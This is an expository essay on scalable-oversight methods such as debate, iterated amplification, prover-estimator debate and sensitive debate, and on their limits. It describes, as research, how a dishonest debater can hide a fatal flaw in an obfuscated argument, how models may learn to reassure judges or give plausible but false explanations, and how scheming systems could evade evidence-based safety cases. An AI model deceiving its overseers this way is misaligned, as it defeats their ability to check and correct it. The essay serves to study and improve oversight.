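They begin with a process far too large to run. It would produce a tree of every possible argument and counterargument, and consult the judges about every leaf. They assume its answers would be mostly true, and want debate to reach the same answers by following one path through the tree. Debate therefore inherits any mistakes the judges would make across the whole tree.

People can't judge every debate, so a model usually has to imitate their judgements. Buhl and colleagues therefore require that people's judgements have limited systematic error compared with the truth, and that the model's have limited systematic error compared with people's. Random errors, such as occasionally misreading a sound experiment, should average out during training, and debaters can't predict them. But if raters tend to believe any result that comes with a graph, debaters will learn to add graphs.

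Developers could look for such errors by running trial debates. In mathematics they could compare the raters' verdicts with known answers, although people who judge well there may not judge well elsewhere. Where nobody knows the answers, developers could check for known biases but might miss others. They would also have to decide how much error is acceptable, and show that the imitating model isn't deliberately misrepresenting human judgement, perhaps to help the model being trained. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they don't think current techniques are enough to turn their sketch into a strong safety argument.

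Correct judgements at the leaves might still not be enough. Suppose Alice argues that a program is safe because it passed every test, and that safe programs can run without supervision. A judge who sees only the first claim may accept it, taking "safe" to mean that no test found a fault, while a judge who sees only the second may accept it, taking "safe" to mean that the program will cause no harm. Both judgements are correct, but it doesn't follow that the program can run without supervision, because "safe" means something different in each claim. Cross-examination could expose the difference, but the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind doesn't include it.

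## The case that splitting a question well already takes the missing knowledge

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes resolved to divide every difficulty he examined into as many parts as he could, and as many as he needed to solve it. Leibniz complained that this rule is of little use until someone explains the art of dividing. He added that a beginner who splits a problem into unsuitable parts may make it harder.

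A well-known puzzle illustrates his complaint. Cut two opposite corners off a chessboard, so that 62 squares remain. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? A beginner might split the question by where the first domino goes, then the second, and so on. She would be busy for a long time, since even the complete coverings of an uncut board number 12,988,816. Someone else might ask three different questions:

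- How many white squares remain? There are 30, if the missing corners were white. (Opposite corners always have the same colour.)
- How many black squares remain? There are 32.
- How many squares of each colour does a domino cover? One.

Thirty-one dominoes would have to cover 31 white squares, and there are only 30, so the answer is no. A child could answer all three questions, but most of the difficulty was in thinking to ask about colour.

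Some critics of decomposition think that splitting a question well normally takes the missing knowledge. They argue that the hard part is finding the right subquestions, and that a person who can find them already has most of the answer. Aristotle objected that the person dividing a question assumes the answers to her subquestions. Leibniz's complaint would apply even if she had a witness who answered every question truthfully, because she would still have to know what to ask.

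The claim is slightly too strong if taken literally. If the missing squares had been one white and one black, the answers to the same questions would have been 31 and 31, which doesn't settle anything. So the person who thinks of colour doesn't yet have the answer. She does have the insight that the other solver lacked, but she didn't get it by splitting the question.

### What colleagues don't write down

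Some modern critics argue from experience at work. They accept that assembly lines and competitive markets divide some problems well, but they think clean divisions are rare. When a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, for example, she doesn't know which of her wishes raise legal questions, and the lawyer doesn't know which of her unstated wishes matter. A business owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a better contract. This problem persists even though people have had good reasons to solve it for centuries. Product designers and programmers have the same trouble.

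Defenders of factored cognition reply that copies of one person would have no office politics, would share the same concepts, and could settle on a way of working once instead of training every new employee. These advantages are real, but colleagues who want the same thing still don't know how much trouble a request will cause until they ask.

Some knowledge also comes to mind only when something prompts it. A programmer may work by the rule that Python programs run the same way on Windows and on a Mac. The rule has exceptions, but it serves her well because when a program contains a file path or calls the operating system, she notices and remembers, without being asked, what can go wrong. In factored cognition, a helper who knows about file paths might answer a question about something else and finish her work before a path comes up.

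Even if the copies can question the same helper again, somebody must first realise that she has something to add. They could instead show every new step to every helper, but 100 steps and 1,000 helpers would require 100,000 readings, and each reader would also need the background. If a helper has an hour and needs fifty minutes to catch up, she has ten minutes left for new work. If the background grows by a fifth, catching up takes the whole hour, however many other helpers there are.

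This evidence comes from human organisations, and critics add that Ought's trials with people working in short relays went poorly. None of this proves that copies would fail in the same way. But to be the main way of supervising AI, decomposition has to succeed in more than a few cases. If a plan depended on 50 subproblems, and each independently had a 98 percent chance of splitting well, there would be only about a 36 percent chance that they all did.

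### Agents who can learn algebra in a day

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky asks whether a system of agents who each understand only a little could invent Hessian-free optimization. The agents are clever but start out knowing only arithmetic, and each runs for at most a day, which is long enough to learn algebra.

Hessian-free optimization is a method for training neural networks. It uses information about how the slope of the error changes in different directions without writing out the full table of those changes, the Hessian. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table would have a trillion entries. Yudkowsky chose the method because he knows of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for an engineer to use. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but this method has no obvious equivalent, and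 someone who didn't understand calculus would be unlikely to invent one.

In one sense the agents could invent the method. If each of them followed a simple rule for writing symbols on paper, together they could run any computer program, including one capable of inventing it. Yudkowsky objects that none of them would understand what the program was doing. He calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who doesn't know Chinese but answers questions in it by following written instructions. The man couldn't use the system to order the food he likes. Similarly, well-meaning agents couldn't make sure that a program they don't understand serves good ends.

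If a programmer outside the group wrote the program, she supplied the knowledge that the agents lacked when she told them how to split the work.

In replies that appear alongside the objections, Christiano accepts that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He thinks misalignment results from particular kinds of optimization inside a system, so the aim is to combine weak agents without introducing any such optimization. He also accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. But he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each has only a short time. He describes the dispute as being about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and hopes to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and his critic would predict different results.

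Part of calculus divides easily. Once someone has written down the rule that the slope of xⁿ is n × xⁿ⁻¹, an agent who knows only algebra can work out that the slope of x³ is 3x², which is 3 when x is 1. Another agent can check this by increasing x from 1 to 1.001, which increases the cube by about 0.003003, roughly three times as much as x. So the agents can share knowledge that someone has already turned into rules. But to invent the rule, one of them would first have to think of asking for the slope at a single point.

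The argument depends heavily on how long each person can work. Yudkowsky grants that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. He says the proposal limits each person to a day because training needs many examples, and there wouldn't be enough if each example took a month. The people who got mathematics from counting to calculus didn't live forever, but each had decades to work and could test their ideas against the world.

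People can also learn from outside results that they have split a problem badly. Christiano offers AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a model for amplification. It searches through possible moves, learns to predict what the search would find, and then searches again with better predictions. Yudkowsky points out that the rules of Go determine who has won, which corrects this process when it goes wrong. He contrasts AlphaGo with an imaginary network whose moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer, but which never receives the result of a game. Repeated training could bring it only to the moves its own judgement would eventually settle on. People who split questions without any outside check on their answers are similarly limited.

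### Skills that come without an explanation

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for seeing the answers to hard problems almost at once. The story goes that when people asked how he had solved one, he said he had realised the answer must be a continued fraction (a fraction with another fraction in its denominator, and so on), asked himself which one, and the answer came to him. It is hard to see how anyone could divide these steps among helpers.

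But ordinary thinking has hidden steps too. Most adults who see 5 × 8 think "40" without noticing any calculation, and people catch balls without knowing how they judge the flight. We tend to speak of intuition only when a result is impressive and we can't explain it afterwards. If a mathematician feels sure of a conjecture and finds a short proof two minutes later, she will cite the proof, although it isn't what convinced her. On this view, all reasoning ultimately depends on steps that the reasoner can't examine. Still, she can replace 5 × 8 with repeated addition, whereas Ramanujan may have had no smaller steps to offer for his results.

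A tree of people can use only the steps its members can already take, because, like the newcomer halfway through the mathematics textbook, they have no time to learn new ones. A tree built from copies of an expert would have the same difficulty with any question that required a skill the expert lacked.

Iterated amplification has an answer to this, because the model practises even if the people don't. Over many rounds of training, it might learn to reach Ramanujan's results in one step, as he did. But its supervisor then couldn't check that step by asking the model to break it into smaller ones.

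Christiano calls a related problem *inaccessible information*. A model may learn something from its data that people can't check directly, and training it on questions they can check may not be enough to make it report this reliably. Suppose a model predicts from medical scans which patients will become ill. Doctors can test the predictions by waiting, but it is harder for them to find out whether the model is detecting early signs of disease or picking up on the different scanner used at a hospital with sicker patients. If the doctors reward explanations that sound right, the model may learn to cite signs of disease in either case. Splitting "Why this patient?" into smaller questions won't help if the doctors ask only about features they already know.

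A proposal called *imitative generalization* tries to put such knowledge into a form that people can use. Instead of training a model to predict the data directly, it searches for a set of notes, z, that would help people to predict the data themselves. It gives each set of notes a score:

score(z) = log₂ P(z) + the sum of log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) over all the examples

P(z) is how plausible people find the notes before they see the data. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that people using the notes would give to the correct answer yᵢ in case xᵢ. People then use the highest-scoring notes to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers. Useful notes may be far too long for anyone to read, so the proposal relies on amplification or debate to work out what people would conclude from them.

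For example, suppose people have to tell huskies from wolves, and every husky in the training photographs is standing on snow. One set of notes says that snow means husky, and the other describes the animals' faces. People give the snow rule a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the description 1 in 10, so the description starts with a lead of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. But snow is easier to recognise. If people give the correct label a probability of 0.99 with the snow rule and 0.95 with the description, the snow rule gains about 0.06 bits per photograph. After 100 photographs it has gained 6 bits and is still slightly behind. After 200 it has gained 12 bits and is ahead, even though it will fail on photographs of huskies on grass.

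Common sense therefore protects people from a bad rule only until the data outweigh it. Sound knowledge that is hard to put into words is also at a disadvantage, because people who use the notes will make more mistakes. If nobody can express what the model has learned in a form people can apply, no notes will capture it.

### Splitting the act of splitting

A defender of decomposition can reply that "How should we split this?" is also a question, so the copies can split that too. In the domino puzzle, a person might ask her copies what is true of every domino placed on the board. They might reply that it covers two squares, which share an edge, and that one is white and the other black. She could then ask another copy whether the missing corners conflict with any of these facts. The group could then solve the puzzle even though no member saw at the start that colour mattered.

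She still had to know that it often helps to look for something that never changes. But this is a general technique, which she could have learned from other puzzles and which would help her with many more. So this reply refutes the claim that a person needs special insight into each problem before she can split it, since a few general methods are sometimes enough.

However, questions about which questions to ask can't go on forever. Eventually a copy has to answer from what she knows, and if no copy thinks of colour, the group will miss it. In the domino puzzle they would at least notice that they had no proof. But if the question is whether a bridge is safe, and no copy thinks to ask about wind, they may return a confident answer that looks complete. The person at the top could ask another copy what they have overlooked, but that copy knows only what the others know.

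Hiring an expert doesn't always solve this, because someone who can't tell a real expert from a convincing fraud may also be unable to tell who is qualified to judge experts.

### Searching through every split

With enough copies, the group wouldn't need good ideas about how to split a question, because it could try every possible split. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10³⁰ ten-word strings, including every ten-word subquestion that uses only those words. The top copy could have other copies examine every string and every combination of a few strings.

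Harth's objection to brute force in chess rules out this search as a method for amplification. Even in the ideal tree, where the amount of computation doesn't matter, someone has to recognise a good split when the search finds one. Suppose one candidate in a trillion is good, and the copies who check the candidates approve one in a million bad ones by mistake. Out of a trillion candidates, they would approve about a million bad ones and at most one good one.

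When a split leads to a short proof, as with the dominoes, checkers can be reliable enough to avoid this problem. For a question like whether a city should build a tram line, a long search is more likely to find a split that only looks convincing. So the search still requires judgement about what makes a good split, and it makes mistakes in that judgement more harmful.

### A split from someone who knows more

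The most promising reply is that a stronger system can propose the split and the person only has to check it, which often takes much less knowledge than finding it. For example, if a friend suggests counting the colours in the domino puzzle, anyone can confirm that this settles it.

But checking might also require a concept that the person lacks. A critic and a defender of debate argued about this in an online discussion, using the example of a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. The inventor demonstrates it to an employer who knows no physics, and one of the employer's engineers objects that perpetual motion is impossible. The inventor plugs something in and the box produces a little electricity, which the employer finds convincing. If the engineer suggests looking at other machines, the inventor can point to the sun, which has kept shining for as long as anyone has watched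 it.

The defender splits the engineer's argument into four claims:

1. Nothing creates or destroys energy. It only changes form.
2. Electricity is a form of energy.
3. The box doesn't have an infinite source of energy.
4. If the other three claims are true, the box can't produce electricity forever.

If the inventor disputes the law of energy, the engineer can split that claim into smaller ones. She might say that people have tested the law many times, the results support it, scientists overwhelmingly accept it, and such evidence justifies great confidence. The defender expects the debate to reach something concrete fairly soon, such as the result of a particular experiment that the employer could run. The employer would then have good grounds for rejecting the box without understanding why it can't work.

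The critic asks what happens if the employer wants to know what "energy" means and can't follow the explanation. A few experiments support a conclusion about every possible machine only for someone who already has a concept that covers all of them. Without one, she would have to consider each type of machine separately. The critic also objects that the first claim isn't quite right, because mass and energy can turn into each other. The claim holds if mass counts as a form of energy, but the employer wouldn't know to specify that.

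Suppose the debate does end with an experiment and the engineer is right about the result. The employer still has to take several things on trust:

- The claims that the inventor didn't dispute are true. If he understands no more physics than she does, his silence is weak evidence.
- The word "energy" means the same thing in all four claims.
- The experiment is a fair test of the law. She can see the result, but someone else told her what it implies.

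Cross-examination can help with some of this, because a judge can notice a contradiction without knowing any physics. But she won't find one if the model is consistently wrong, or if a word changes meaning without her realizing it.

The two sides also disagree about how large the gap between judge and debater will be. The defender doesn't expect the debaters' concepts to stay beyond judges who have unlimited time and explanation, and would keep the gap small by aligning AI systems in stages. The critic thinks that gaps this large are already common between people. The example can't settle this, but it shows that the defender needs both a way to reach a simple experiment and some reason for the employer to think that the experiment bears on the box.

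For a debate to work, Irving also requires that the first debater, the stronger party, know how to answer the claims correctly. The knowledge needed to split the question must therefore exist before the debate begins. This reply accepts much of what the critics say about finding a good split, but it denies that the judge has to find it.

### Who can judge an argument about alignment?

The difficulty is most serious when the question is whether an AI system is safe. Yudkowsky has asked how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could be justified in trusting an AI's arguments. In his example, a foundation holds an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong about the risks of AI, and the judges give the prize to someone who says the risks are even smaller than the foundation thought. An AI trained on such verdicts would learn to reassure the judges. Splitting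 the essays into claims would help only if the judges were less biased about single claims than about whole essays.

One reply is that developers could judge how an AI reasons instead of what it concludes. They could train it largely on tasks whose answers they can check, then see whether it responds to new evidence by changing its mind the way the most reasonable people do. If it does, and if it isn't deceiving them, they could let it work on alignment for longer than any person could. Judging the reasoning takes less knowledge of the subject, because people can often recognise careful reasoning about a subject they don't know well. But developers would have to assume that an AI that reasons carefully where they can check its answers also does so where they can't.

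Yudkowsky and Irving debated scalable oversight for ninety minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying he expects "superalignment" to be beyond the reach of current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving indicated he strongly disagreed.

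## Whether errors in the sub-answers cancel or add up

Even someone who splits a question well will get some of the parts wrong. How much this matters depends mainly on the combination rule.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and its conclusion follows only if every step is right. If each step is 99 percent reliable and the errors are independent, the whole argument holds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Raising that to 95 percent would require each step to be about 99.95 percent reliable.

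Errors can cancel out in a majority vote. Suppose 99 people judge whether a painting is a forgery, and each is right 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

In Fermi's estimate of the number of piano tuners, a figure that is too high can offset one that is too low. Suppose he multiplies five figures, and each is equally likely to be twice or half the true value. There are 32 combinations of errors. In 20 of them the estimate is off by a factor of only 2, in 10 by a factor of 8, and in 2 by a factor of 32.

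All three calculations assume independent errors. If the 99 judges learned about forgeries from the same unreliable book and always agree, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. Shared errors can help a chain. If the steps of the 100-step argument always fail together, the argument holds 99 percent of the time. But if the errors never coincide, exactly one step is always wrong and the argument never holds. So when each step is 99 percent reliable, the reliability of the whole argument can be anywhere from 0 to 99 percent.

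### Multiplying too many doubts

People who know how quickly probabilities shrink over a long chain of steps can make the opposite mistake and doubt the conclusion too much. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each. Multiplied together, those chances come to about 2 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*.

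Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to warn against a method that can make almost anything look improbable. He describes three mistakes:

- People multiply the chances they would give each stage today, when they should ask how likely each stage is if all the earlier ones have gone well.
- They forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place.
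- They avoid extreme numbers. If ten stages each have a 95 percent chance, the outcome has a 60 percent chance. Someone who cautiously says 80 percent for each stage will get 11 percent.

The correct rule for three stages is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose a jar of sweets is all red, all green or all blue, with equal chances. The chance that the first ten sweets drawn are all blue is one third, because if the first is blue the rest must be too. Someone who treated the draws as independent would multiply ten thirds together and get 1 in 59,049.

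This rule is hard to apply to real events, even for people who know it. The blogger Jeff Kaufman had split the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead to revive them later) works into about thirty steps. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if the early steps went well, cryonics might have become a large and successful industry by then, which would make the later steps more likely. Kaufman would have had to adjust each figure for every such possibility.

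Silver's case is weaker evidence than it looks. By March, market prices reflected how convincingly Trump had passed the first four stages, whereas a forecast made in August also had to allow for him barely passing them. Yudkowsky grants that a low figure in advance may have been reasonable. His advice never to reason this way also seems too strong. Another reader, who had taken part in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters routinely multiplied the probabilities of stages. The multiplication rule is valid, and the errors come from the probabilities people put into it.

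### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but in a debate, one side may deliberately split the problem so that an error is hard to find. Barnes and Christiano ran into this when they tested debate with people, and described it in *Debate update* (2020).

The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong. At first the dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, or used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano stopped this by requiring debaters to make definite claims and by introducing cross-examination. But they found no rule that stopped another tactic. A dishonest debater could often support a wrong answer with a long argument containing a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't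 locate. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

They call this the obfuscated argument problem. A version in formal logic shows how to build such an argument. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which one. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and logicians count the second as true.

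Alice then splits both claims with a similar trick, so that a true claim yields two true parts and a false claim yields one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, and only one is false. A judge who checks 100 leaves at random will miss the false one about nine times out of ten.

Barnes and Christiano give four conditions for the problem:

1. A few flawed steps are enough to make the argument invalid.
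2. The argument is so large that checking steps at random is unlikely to turn up a flaw.
3. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaw is.
4. When an honest debater gives a long, sound argument, she can't convince the judge that her opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

The last condition matters because the judge sees almost the same thing whether the argument is sound or obfuscated. In both cases, one debater presents a complicated argument and says that a flaw is unlikely, while the other says that there is probably a flaw somewhere but can't point to it. The steps the judge checks all turn out to be right if the argument is sound, and nearly all do if it is obfuscated.

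Honest arguments weren't noticeably short, either. In two examples, Barnes and Christiano already had around 30 claims after expanding less than half of an honest argument. At the leaves, the gap between the two sides was at most about 100 percent versus 96 percent, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the honest debater.

The evidence comes from one team's trials, and Barnes said the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. The logical example doesn't depend on those trials, but it shows only that obfuscated arguments exist. Real debaters might rarely be able to make a convincing one.

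### Why an equally able opponent doesn't help

In the earlier debate about how many primes there are up to 16, Bob could always find the half of the range with the wrong count. Suppose instead that Alice claims a certain number, hundreds of digits long, is prime. A quick test shows Bob that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but not what they are. Alice then splits her claim in two, saying that there are no such factors below some number X and none above it. To know which claim to dispute, Bob would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for such numbers.

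The theorem that debate can settle every question in PSPACE avoids this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob could find the factor. If the debaters have equal but limited power, Alice's job is much easier than Bob's, because she can write a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is, while he has to find it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could probably explain to the judge why his test is easy to check and why factors are hard to find, so that his failure to find one proves little. But in physics, the honest debater may distrust an argument because she has solved many problems and this way of setting one up usually gets messy. That may be a good reason, but it is hard to defend to a judge who hasn't solved any.

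Iterated amplification has an equivalent problem. A person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer reliably, and get a wrong result that looks like a right one unless someone checks the whole tree of subquestions.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to expose it when it is wrong. That is possible if the argument is short, or if it is so robust that only many flaws together could make its conclusion false. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either sort of argument.

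### Asking Bob only for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* is based on robust arguments, and in it Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true and how far the parts tend to be true or false together. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits that part, and Bob gives probabilities for the new parts.

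If Bob's new probabilities imply a different figure for the part than the one he gave before, Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of the change and loses points if she predicted the opposite. At the last level, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice can only choose at random, so she will usually choose a true part, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by just ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains very little by lying.

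But a dishonest Bob could use the same defence against a sound argument. Suppose Alice correctly defends a claim with 100 true steps, all of them necessary. Bob says that the claim is certainly false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step has a 99 percent chance of being right. He is completely wrong about the claim but only one percentage point off about each step. The protocol can't distinguish him from an honest Bob facing an obfuscated argument.

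Alice therefore has to offer a *stable decomposition*, one whose overall answer doesn't depend on just a few of its sub-answers. More precisely, a split is ρ-stable, for a number ρ (rho), if the combined answer has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. For a chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the bound is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. The combined answer would always be wrong if exactly one step were wrong each time.

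If Alice can answer every subquestion and has a stable way to split the claim, she can guarantee herself a minimum reward by telling the truth, whatever Bob does. If she often gives wrong answers, Bob can keep her average reward below that minimum, even when her splits are unstable. So the protocol may reject a true claim for lack of a stable argument, but that is the safer kind of error, and Alice can't expect to gain from an obfuscated argument.

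The guarantee concerns averages over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its method for constructing one needs the right answers at every step, so nobody could use it. Developers would have to hope that training finds such a strategy. The bound on the strategy's size includes a factor of 8 to the power q for a split into q parts, which is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten.

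The first version of the proof, from 2025, also contained an error. It defined stability using the probability of each part given the earlier parts. Three researchers who joined the project found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 revision, which uses the separate probability of each part.

### Whether stable arguments are common

In their summary *Prover-Estimator Debate*, written before the correction, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that an argument can be stable if enough independent evidence supports its conclusion. They ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell that the pieces are independent.

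In a comment on their summary, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. The protocol doesn't solve her original examples. Her question had always been how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and rejecting both is an easy way to avoid being fooled. Any argument that needs all its steps to be right, such as a mathematical proof, fails the stability test. Irving agreed with her comment.

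The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched also depends on this stability assumption, because it relies on debate without obfuscated arguments.

Irving also said that the two debaters must have similar knowledge and ability. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might know where the flaw is and steer the debate away from it in ways he couldn't counter.

### Ninety-nine papers

A newer protocol needs even less from Bob. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a social-science AI system that must defend a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50.

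Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about a quarter, of picking a false one, even if he knows nothing about social science.

Now suppose Alice says that only 50 papers qualify. A single false entry could then decide the answer, and a random check would find it only one time in fifty. The protocol lets Bob object that this split is too sensitive. If he is right, Alice loses, even if she is honest and has no better argument. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable when the entries are human judgements, because we should distrust a conclusion that depends on getting every one of them right.

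They use a measure called *fractional block sensitivity*. Bob gives every sub-answer a weight so that any set of sub-answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them changed has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight over all the sub-answers that satisfies this rule, and Bob chooses weights that reach it. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false answers form one of these sets. Bob picks a sub-answer with probability proportional to its weight, so his chance of picking a false one is at least 1 divided by the fractional block sensitivity.

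With 66 claimed papers, Bob can give each a weight of 1/17. Any 17 of them then weigh 1, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. The measure turns out to be equivalent to the stability number ρ. Here are some other cases:

| Rule for combining 99 entries | Entries Alice says are true | Fewest that must be false if she is wrong | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
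| Majority | 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Majority | 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| Majority | 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All must hold | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1% |

Checking whether a paper is correct may be too hard for a person. Alice then has to split that question too, and keep splitting for d levels until a person can judge the remaining questions. If the sensitivity is at most ρ at every level, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

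With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, the judge has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a lie in a single debate. Running the debate 191 times raises that chance to at least 95 percent and takes 191 human judgements, while the full tree has 99³, or 970,299, leaves. The number of judgements needed still rises quickly with depth, since ten levels give 4¹⁰, which is more than a million.

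### What the new protocol guarantees

If Alice's answer is right and she can split the question into parts that she can answer without exceeding the sensitivity limit, she can win every time, whatever Bob does. If her answer is wrong, her chance of being caught is at least 1 in ρᵈ, no matter what strategy she uses. These guarantees hold for each question, whereas those of prover-estimator debate hold only on average. Each debater also does best by being honest, however the other plays. In the older protocol, Bob's best strategy depended on Alice's, which Li and colleagues expect would make training less stable.

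Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on Alice's answers, not which of them are false. A judge who could calculate the weights could do his part herself, so in this protocol the second debater contributes hardly any knowledge of the subject. The protection comes from random checks and the ban on sensitive arguments. Chen and colleagues' method for questioning a single adviser relies on a special case of the same condition, since it works when a result would survive changes to 5 percent of the judgements behind it.

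Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask for a person's verdict but can't examine how the person reached it. Suppose every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the leaf questions are different. Then being right with probability at least 1 − ε takes at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ human judgements. In the example with three levels, being right 95 percent of the time takes at least 58 judgements. This holds even if the judge can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help her. Whichever answers she tends to check, there is a set she seldom checks that would reverse the conclusion if changed, and Alice can put her lies there.

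So better rules won't solve the problem of sensitive arguments while human verdicts remain a black box. The theorem about a single adviser would require someone to write human judgement out as mathematics, which Li and colleagues think is implausible.

One way to work within the limit is to use different methods to check different kinds of claims. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and debate could deal with empirical claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. This would help only if the important questions divide into these two kinds, and a plan that needs twenty uncertain things to go right fits neither.

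### When the sub-answers depend on one another

Everyone in the example agrees that a majority of papers settles the question, and a human can say definitely whether each entry is true. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the AI safety questions we most need to answer are not like that. The paper concerns a plan in which AI systems do much of the research needed to decide whether the next system is safe. Somebody has to combine that research into a single estimate of the probability that the next system is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal.

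In one example, an AI system produces ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, their combined evidence is strong. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, they all fail.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose scheming and not scheming seemed equally likely before the research, and each paper's result is four times as likely if the system isn't scheming. Ten independent results would bring the probability of scheming down to about one in a million. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming system would produce the reassuring results just as often as a safe one. The probability of scheming is then about one in eleven, even if each paper reported its own findings correctly.

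Checking pairs of papers for common assumptions may not be enough, because papers can be dependent as a set even when every pair is independent. In the earlier example of a lamp with two switches, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict the position of the other or whether the lamp is on, but any two of the three determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make the problem worse, since copies of one model share their training and may share its mistakes. Human reviewers also share biases.

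They say that existing protocols, including debate and amplification, can't properly recombine uncertain and correlated sub-answers. Stability gives a partial answer. In the 66-paper example, if each entry has at most a 1 percent chance of being false, the conclusion has at most about a 4 percent chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. But this bound doesn't justify the much greater confidence that independent evidence would give, and it assumes that a majority of papers settles the question.

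For the probability of scheming, nobody has such a rule. The ten papers had the same individual strengths in both calculations, but the answers differed by a factor of about 100,000, so no rule that uses only those strengths can give the right answer in both cases. Someone also has to find out what the papers have in common. That can be another subquestion, but someone must think to ask it, and the answer will itself be uncertain. The revised prover-estimator protocol lets Bob say how sub-answers are related, but it still needs an agreed rule for turning a set of definite answers into a definite conclusion.

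Bowkis and colleagues add that some subquestions will remain matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a different model. Splitting still helps if people judge such parts better than they judge the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often they do. Random checks don't catch a mistake that all the judges share, because Li and colleagues' protocol treats the human verdict at a leaf as correct.

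A safety team that relied on fewer papers would have fewer dependencies to understand, but it would have to trust whoever chose the papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI system write a few new papers that capture what a large body of research found. A second system would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone, and its success would measure how much the new papers had preserved. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing AI systems on forecasts of correlated events, and testing oversight methods on tasks where non-experts judge and experts know the right answers.

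### What remains open

The theory doesn't establish how often people can find stable arguments for questions they care about. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her physics trials could plausibly have done better with more independent lines of evidence. It is also possible that her recipe for obfuscated arguments rarely works in practice. But a model may have learned things for which it has no short, stable argument. Her example is a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing translations.

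She also hopes for a protocol that could detect when debaters would be able to find a flaw if one existed. A judge could then trust some long, sensitive arguments, such as a proof whose every lemma a mathematician can quickly assess. Nobody has yet found such a protocol, but the lower bound doesn't completely rule it out, because it covers only protocols that treat human judgement as a black box.

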